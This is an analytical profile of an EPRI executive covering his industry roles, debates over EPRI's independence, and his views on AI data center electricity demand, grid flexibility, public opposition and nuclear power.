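Mansoor has held several positions in professional and industry bodies, though biographies seldom date them. He is a senior member of the IEEE, the international engineers' association, and was one by March 2017, when Public Utilities Fortnightly interviewed him. At that time he was also on the board of the Energy Production and Infrastructure Center at the University of North Carolina at Charlotte. A 2022 conference biography on the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's website still lists that post as current, but a biography from the United States Energy Association lists it as a past one. Both describe his vice presidency of the US National Committee of CIGRE, the international council on large electric systems, as over.

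He has also been a participant in the executive committee of the Nuclear Energy Institute, the nuclear industry's trade association. The institute's *Board of Directors & Executive Committee* (2022) lists him as ex officio, meaning that the role came with his job at EPRI. The heads of the three main utility associations had the same status. He was not one of the 58 listed board members.

EPRI leads the US committee of the World Energy Council, an international body of energy organizations. H. Delano Roosevelt, a former head of the US-Saudi Business Council, became the committee's chair in February 2026. In the council's announcement, Mansoor welcomed Roosevelt's contacts in the Gulf, where EPRI has an office.

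### How independent is EPRI?

EPRI presents itself as neutral. Its T&D World profile, *Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI)*, says that it does not advocate for any company, sector or technology. In 2020 Mansoor told Rosenberg, "We are the industry's research arm", though he added that its focus was on society. In 2023 he said that EPRI works with the industry but is independent. Both statements can be true if he means that no single company controls the results, but they are harder to reconcile if independence means having no stake in what utilities want. Utilities pay for most of the research and dominate the board that chose him.

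In August 2025, the Energy and Policy Institute, a watchdog group that campaigns against the influence of utilities and fossil fuel companies, criticized SMARTargets, EPRI's draft method for power companies to set their own climate targets. In *Utility-backed climate framework could weaken emissions targets*, the group objected that EPRI had promoted the draft as rigorous and transparent without disclosing that utilities' membership dues supplied about half of EPRI's funding, more than $238 million in 2024, or that utility executives dominated its board.

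It also objected to the draft's emphasis on uncertainty in climate science and in the possible routes to lower emissions. Critics feared that utilities would use this to justify delay. Steven Clarke of Ceres, a group that promotes sustainable investing, called the draft "a step backward". According to the article, the utility Ameren had already used earlier EPRI research to argue that it did not need an independent check on whether its targets were based on science.

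EPRI's spokesperson, Rachel Gantz, answered that the method had gone through a rigorous process with scientific, utility and public input, including independent peer review, and would help companies set targets in line with science and international goals. EPRI did not directly answer the questions about disclosure. It had chosen the reviewers itself and released their comments only after 30 days of the 45-day public comment period had passed.

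The objection about disclosure is sound. EPRI's tax returns show its funding, but people asked to comment on a method should not have to look up who paid for it. The charge that the method would weaken targets was a prediction about a draft, and the article did not show that any company had yet used it to weaken its targets.

EPRI's energy modelling raises a similar but milder problem. Gas companies helped pay for the net-zero study, and the Interstate Natural Gas Association of America, which represents pipeline companies, welcomed it in *Natural Gas Infrastructure Will Be Essential to Meet Decarbonization Goals*. EPRI's updated version is less favourable to the gas industry than that headline suggests. Gas plants remain in every scenario to meet peaks in demand, but they often run less and burn a changing mix of fuels.

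Funding probably matters least in work like the Brentwood trial, where the emissions readings match what chemistry predicts. It probably matters more for SMARTargets, which sets the standard utilities would use to judge their own conduct.

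## The case he makes about AI and electricity

By mid-2026, Mansoor had spent about 90% of his time for three years on AI and the power it needs, he said in Cleaning Up's *AI Has An Electricity Problem*. This long interview with Michael Liebreich, the energy analyst who founded BloombergNEF, is the fullest account of Mansoor's views, though Liebreich disputed many of them. Mansoor had first heard of a gigawatt-scale data center almost three years earlier, at a meeting of developers and hyperscalers, companies such as Google and Microsoft that run very large data centers. He now thinks the demand is real and that existing grids can meet much of it if data centers are willing to use less power at times. He worries more about public opposition than about equipment shortages.

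### EPRI's scenarios and his own figure

Wilson, Blanford and colleagues (2026), in *Powering Intelligence 2026*, EPRI's main study of the subject, project that data centers will use 9% to 17% of US electricity by 2030, up from 4% to 5% today. The range depends on how many planned projects companies actually finish. EPRI's *Powering Intelligence 2026 FAQs* (2026) give the share of projects at each stage that each scenario expects to be running by 2030:

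| Scenario | Under construction | Advanced planning | Early planning | Share of US electricity in 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Most | 25% | None | 9% |
| Medium | All | 75% | 10% | 13% |
| High | All | All | 30% | 17% |

An earlier EPRI study had put the share at up to 9%, which is now the low end of the new range. Through 2028, that range roughly agrees with projections by Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, which used expected shipments of chips and equipment instead of lists of building projects.

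Mansoor's own figure is about 100 gigawatts of new capacity by 2032. This is close to the High scenario in EPRI's study, reached two years later, although he called the study "already obsolete" when it was only months old. *Powering Intelligence*, a short brief on the study by Blanford, Wilson and colleagues, puts the rated power of US data centers' computing equipment at 35 to 44 gigawatts in 2024 and 56 to 132 gigawatts in 2030. The High scenario therefore adds about 90 gigawatts in six years. Later in the interview, Mansoor made the much safer claim that "60, 80, 100 gigawatt" was realistic.

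Liebreich suggested that US peak demand was around 450 gigawatts, and Mansoor agreed that 100 gigawatts would be a quarter of it. The actual peak is far higher. Demand in the 48 contiguous states reached a record 759 gigawatts on 29 July 2025, according to EIA's *U.S. electricity peak demand set new records twice in July* (2025). An extra 100 gigawatts would be about 13% of that. Liebreich's figure is closer to average demand, which is roughly 470 gigawatts based on EPRI's estimates of data centers' consumption and their share of the total.

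### The bet with Liebreich

Liebreich forecast in 2024 that the United States would add 30 gigawatts by 2030, and he now thinks about 50 by 2032 is realistic. He and Mansoor bet a dinner on whether the total will reach 100 gigawatts by 2032, but they did not settle what counts toward it. Mansoor spoke of "installed capacity" and Liebreich of "additional AI compute". Data centers also do other work, and EPRI attributes only 15% to 25% of their current electricity use to AI. A data center's peak demand is also usually well below its rated capacity.

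Liebreich based his main objection on a forecast by Jigar Shah, a former head of the US Energy Department's loan office. Shah estimated that companies had added only 2.5 gigawatts of AI computing in 2025. He assumed that annual additions would grow rapidly, from 3 gigawatts in 2026 and 5 in 2027 to about 10 in 2030, for a total of 34. To reach 100 by 2032, companies would have to add the other 66 in two years, or 33 a year, more than three times the 2030 rate. Shah expected shortages of transformers, chips, memory and skilled workers to limit growth.

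Mansoor did not dispute the calculation, but said he would not call anything impossible after the changes he had seen in regulation and markets. A better answer is that Shah's starting point may be too low. Goldman Sachs forecast in May 2026 that power demand from US data centers would rise from 31 gigawatts in 2025 to 66 in 2027 (Trabish, 2026, *Data centers are ready to negotiate flexibility for speed*). At that pace, about 17 gigawatts a year, demand would grow by Mansoor's 100 gigawatts in six years. But this is a forecast for all data centers, not a count of AI machines already running, and the pace would have to hold until 2032.

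Mansoor and Liebreich both distrust the connection queue, the list of projects that have asked to join a grid. Liebreich's example was Texas, with 410 gigawatts in the queue for what he called a 77-gigawatt grid. Texas demand has since peaked at 91.1 gigawatts, according to EIA's *Hourly peak load in ERCOT set a new record* (2026), but the queue is still more than four times that. Mansoor said a deposit of $5 million for a 500-megawatt connection removes speculators from the queue. Liebreich doubted it, since a data center that size costs about $30 billion and a developer hoping to sell a portfolio of projects for billions would gladly pay the deposit.

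Mansoor prefers to look at the order books that makers of gas turbines and transformers report every quarter. Orders are better evidence than requests because customers commit money to them and factories can deliver only a limited amount. But orders can still be misleading. Liebreich recalled that solar companies in the 2000s, anxious to prove they could grow, signed contracts for silicon at $400 to $500 a kilogram, when it had cost $20 before the boom and fell back to $20 afterwards. Mansoor expects a stock market correction too, but thinks AI will matter more than canals, railways, cars and printing combined. Even if he is right, a utility can't work out from that how much to build by 2032.

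He said he cares less about the exact number than the rate of growth, which he put at three to four times that of recent decades. EPRI's scenarios broadly support this, with total US demand growing by 2% to 3.6% a year, compared with 0.8% from 2019 to 2024. Utilities have grown that fast before. "100 gigawatts seems like a lot. But we have done it," he told an EPRI seminar in August 2025, according to EPRI Journal's *When Knowledge Demands Power* (2025). He added that new factories would need another 50 gigawatts that most US utilities had not planned for.

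### The half-empty hotel

Mansoor compares the grid to a hotel that is full on public holidays and half empty the rest of the year. The owner will eventually need new rooms, but should fill the empty ones first. Engineers measure how steady demand is with the load factor, which is average demand divided by peak demand. For the United States as a whole, it is about 62%, based on average demand of 470 gigawatts and a peak of 759. Mansoor's figure of 50% is still plausible for the use of power plants and lines, because utilities build more of them than the peak requires.

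A data center that runs at full power all year adds to peak demand, so the utility has to build capacity for it, but one that can cut its use on the few days of highest demand can use existing spare capacity. New transmission lines are slow to arrive. *EPRI’s Headroom Framework* (Manjuré, 2026) shows that the United States built about 350 miles a year of the largest lines from 2020 to 2023, down from 1,700 a year in the early 2010s.

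Mansoor counts at least six ways for a data center to cut its draw, and named these:

- slow down or pause computing jobs that are not urgent
- send jobs to a data center somewhere else
- run the backup generators, which most sites already have, perhaps on hydrotreated vegetable oil
- switch to a microgrid that can power the site by itself
- use batteries

EPRI tests these methods in DCFlex, a research program that more than 60 companies pay for, including Google, Meta, NVIDIA and many utilities. Its other main product is Flex MOSAIC, a classification released in March 2026. Mansoor's explanation for it was that data center companies and utilities did not mean the same thing by "flexible". In a statement quoted by Riley (2026), he called flexibility "the third leg of the speed-to-power stool", alongside generation and transmission. The classes, as set out in EPRI's *DCFlex* (2026), are:

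| Class | Notice | Length of each cut | Share of the year |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: critical peaks | Day ahead | Under 5 hours | About 1% |
| B: frequent peaks | Day ahead | Under 5 hours | 5% or more |
| C: A and B, plus long shortages | Day ahead | 24 hours or more | Under 10% |
| D: A and B, plus fast response | Over 5 minutes | Under 2 hours | Over 8% |
| E: all of these | Over 5 minutes | 24 hours or more | Over 30% |

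For classes C and D, the figures describe the added service. More than 50 organizations have signed a letter of support, but signing commits them to little. EPRI's *An Open Letter to the Power and Digital Infrastructure Industries* describes the framework as non-binding.

The trials show that the computing methods work on a small scale. *Turning AI Data Centers into Grid-Interactive Assets* (2025) describes a test in Phoenix in which software from the start-up Emerald AI cut the power of a cluster of 256 AI chips by 25% for three hours. In December 2025 another test moved up to 100% of a small computing load from Virginia to Chicago. The most demanding trial took place in London the same month. According to EPRI's *Data Center Flexible Load Initiative (DCFlex)*, the cluster there met every one of more than 200 power targets, some of them given without warning. It cut its power draw by up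 to 40% in less than a minute, while urgent jobs still got the service they were promised.

EPRI listed the London trial under "In-production Tests", but the operator had taken the cluster out of production for it. The test therefore provides little evidence of how paying customers would respond to delays. Size is another limitation. *Power-Flexible AI Data Centers* (2026), by researchers from Emerald AI, EPRI and other companies, reports results from a 130-kilowatt cluster, and a one-gigawatt site would be more than 7,000 times larger. EPRI planned a test at nearly 100 megawatts in Manassas, Virginia, for late 2026.

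### Will companies trade cuts for speed?

Liebreich accepted the use of batteries and generators but doubted that anyone would slow down the computing itself. He said a one-gigawatt data center costs about $60 billion and always has another job waiting to run. Mansoor replied that the owner might have to choose between waiting five years for full power and connecting in three years on the condition that it slow down "five times a year". He thought most owners would take the earlier date.

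The arithmetic strongly supports his case. Starting two years early gives a data center 17,520 extra hours of operation. A Class A data center would face cuts during about 88 hours a year, and if each cut took 40% of its power, it would lose the equivalent of 35 hours at full power. Even a Class E data center, with such cuts for 30% of the year, would take almost 17 years to lose what it gained by starting early. A company that covers the cuts with batteries need not lose any computing.

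Companies do seem willing in principle. In September 2026 Google, NVIDIA and Emerald AI started an alliance to promote flexible data centers. Sivaram (2026), in *Data centers can be good citizens*, said it had 18 members. But Varun Sivaram runs Emerald AI, which sells the software, and joining an alliance is a much smaller commitment than giving up power. Stronger evidence comes from companies with projects at stake. An executive at TeraWulf, which is building a 750-megawatt AI data center, told Trabish that nobody who wants grid power at scale can have it for "100% of the hours". Muthiah and Parmar (2026), in *How load flexibility buys time for America’s data center boom*, similarly write that in places short of power, new customers increasingly have to bring either their own supply or flexibility.

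The harder problem is deciding who controls when a data center's power is cut. Silicon Valley Power, a California utility, told Trabish that it must be able to disconnect a data center itself if the owner wants a faster connection, and called this "non-negotiable". Anuja Ratnayake, who leads DCFlex, said that data center companies find this very hard to accept because a sudden cut could damage their equipment. Suddenly losing a gigawatt of demand would also disturb the grid. Mansoor studied a much smaller version of this problem in the 1990s, when he modelled the combined effect of many computers on the power supply. Portland General Electric said that ordinary bill credits are too small to persuade AI companies to give up profitable work.

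Utilities and data centers still had no standard contract in June 2026. The trials measured how well computers follow a signal, not how much sooner a utility will connect them, so the two-year saving remains an assumption. Canary Media quoted an unnamed utility executive second-hand as saying that a utility with a five-year backlog could connect flexible data centers "tomorrow". Federal regulators have since moved in that direction, ordering grid operators on 18 June 2026 to provide transmission for large customers that can be flexible.

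### Public opposition

Mansoor told Liebreich that public acceptance would be the "number one bottleneck" of the next five years, ahead of a market crash or a shortage of turbines. He compared today's opposition with earlier resistance to railways, cars and electricity. He said doctors once warned that travelling at 25 miles an hour would damage the brain, and that rural Americans called the car the "devil's wagon". His main example was the Ottoman Empire, which he said banned electricity from 1880 to 1910 and never caught up with Britain and Germany.

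Mansoor said that Britain created a national electricity board and Germany created Siemens in those same thirty years, but Siemens dates from 1847 and Britain's Central Electricity Board from 1926. His comparison also leaves out the technologies that people were right to resist. He called the critics reasonable people with concerns that the industry had to address properly, and did not use the comparison to dismiss them.

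Liebreich answered that today's complaints are about real harms, such as higher bills and dirtier air. In Virginia, he said, electricity prices were soaring and payments to keep power plants available had risen by 800%. He added that people who profit from AI have strong political connections and that nobody seems to be enforcing limits on them. Mansoor thought fear of AI itself was driving much of the opposition, and pointed to college graduates who had booed speakers for mentioning it. The booing shows that some students dislike AI, but it doesn't explain why a town objects to a data center.

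He also called Virginia "the wrong example" because it already has so many data centers. He preferred Louisiana, where he said revenue from a data center was paying for teachers' bonuses. But EPRI's projections suggest that some other states may become more like Virginia. Data centers already use more than a quarter of Virginia's electricity and could use roughly 40% to 60% by 2030, when up to seven other states could pass 20%.

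One of his remedies, running backup generators for more hours, could worsen the air pollution that people complain about because it would produce more exhaust near their homes. EPRI is testing whether vegetable oil makes the exhaust cleaner. Under current policies, EPRI expects natural gas to supply most of the new power.

### "Win-Win Watts"

Mansoor argues that data centers should lower electricity bills. "Win-Win Watts", the January 2026 paper behind this argument, studies when new demand can make electricity cheaper for existing customers, according to EPRI's *Thought Leadership* page. Much of a utility's cost is fixed, so selling more power can spread that cost over more units.

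Suppose a utility spends $1 billion a year to sell 10 billion kilowatt-hours, or 10 cents each. A data center buys another 2 billion. If serving it costs $100 million a year, the average cost falls to about 9.2 cents. If the utility has to build new plants and lines, and serving the data center costs $300 million a year instead, the average rises to about 10.8 cents, and other customers pay more unless the data center covers the difference.

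Mansoor wants data center companies to pay for the generation and transmission they need, and says they are ready to. Liebreich mentioned two promises from the industry, a pledge by the AI company Anthropic in February 2026 not to drive up local power prices and a voluntary agreement between hyperscalers and the Trump administration the next month. Both men criticized the British government for offering data centers cheap power in Scotland when the companies wanted a fast connection. Mansoor would also like the companies to pay for schools and lower local property taxes. EPRI had 13 case studies of communities that had benefited, and he hoped for 300 within a year.

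He went further than the paper's question when he told Liebreich that the "only way" to restrain rising rates was to bring in more demand. But flexibility also helps restrain rates, as does anything that lowers the utility's costs. The utilities that fund EPRI also gain from higher sales, and DTECH's *Opening Keynote* (2026) advertised his speech that May as one about the opportunity data center demand offers them.

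### Nuclear power

Mansoor does not expect small modular reactors, built largely in factories, to free technology companies from the limits of the grid soon, as some of them hope. More than half of EPRI's thousand engineers and technologists work on nuclear power, but he expects new designs to supply between 500 megawatts and one gigawatt by 2032, at most about 1% of the capacity in his bet. Reopening closed plants could add about two gigawatts, and upgrades could increase the output of operating ones.

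His reason is that builders have to repeat a design before anyone knows its cost. He wants the industry to choose three or four of some 50 designs and build eight to ten reactors of each. He argues that the industry could estimate the price reliably only after that, and could then build a hundred. Liebreich thought ten was too few, since aircraft makers need hundreds of orders to bring their prices down. Liebreich calculated that matching today's wind and solar output would take 2,000 300-megawatt reactors. Mansoor largely agreed about the timing and expects nuclear power to reach that scale around 2045.

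They disagreed more about what the reactors would be for. Liebreich argued that as wind and solar grow, a grid needs plants that can fill occasional gaps, and that a reactor left idle for much of the year is very expensive. Mansoor replied that somebody has to pay for insurance against "eight days once in four years" without enough wind or sun. Gas turbines suit that job better, because they cost much less to keep in reserve. Mansoor's better argument was that countries will have to replace old power plants over the next 30 to 50 years and will want more than one kind. He refused to predict a price before the first ten reactors exist, but then said that nuclear power could compete with any other round-the-clock source.

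Mansoor agreed to a test under which he will be "very optimistic" if builders have started work on 30 advanced reactors by 2028, with ten in the United States, ten in China and ten elsewhere. In mid-2026 he counted perhaps two confirmed commercial projects in North America.

### AI as a tool for utilities

Mansoor also wants utilities to use AI themselves. At the 2025 seminar he called coordinating flexibility the "holy grail" for AI in the power industry. Batteries, car chargers and customers' appliances could adjust their use of power, but there are too many for human operators to direct one by one. He saw EPRI's role as standardizing how the devices communicate. These devices may soon include computers in homes, since he expects companies to start putting AI chips in houses and empty offices within a year.

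EPRI appointed Rémi Raphael, formerly of the solar developer Origis Energy, as its first chief AI officer in 2025. According to CDO Magazine's *EPRI Appoints Remi Raphael as Chief AI Officer* (2025), his work connects with the Open Power AI Consortium, which has more than 100 members and is building an AI model for the power industry. Utilities could use such tools to predict equipment failures, monitor the grid and decide which power plants to run.
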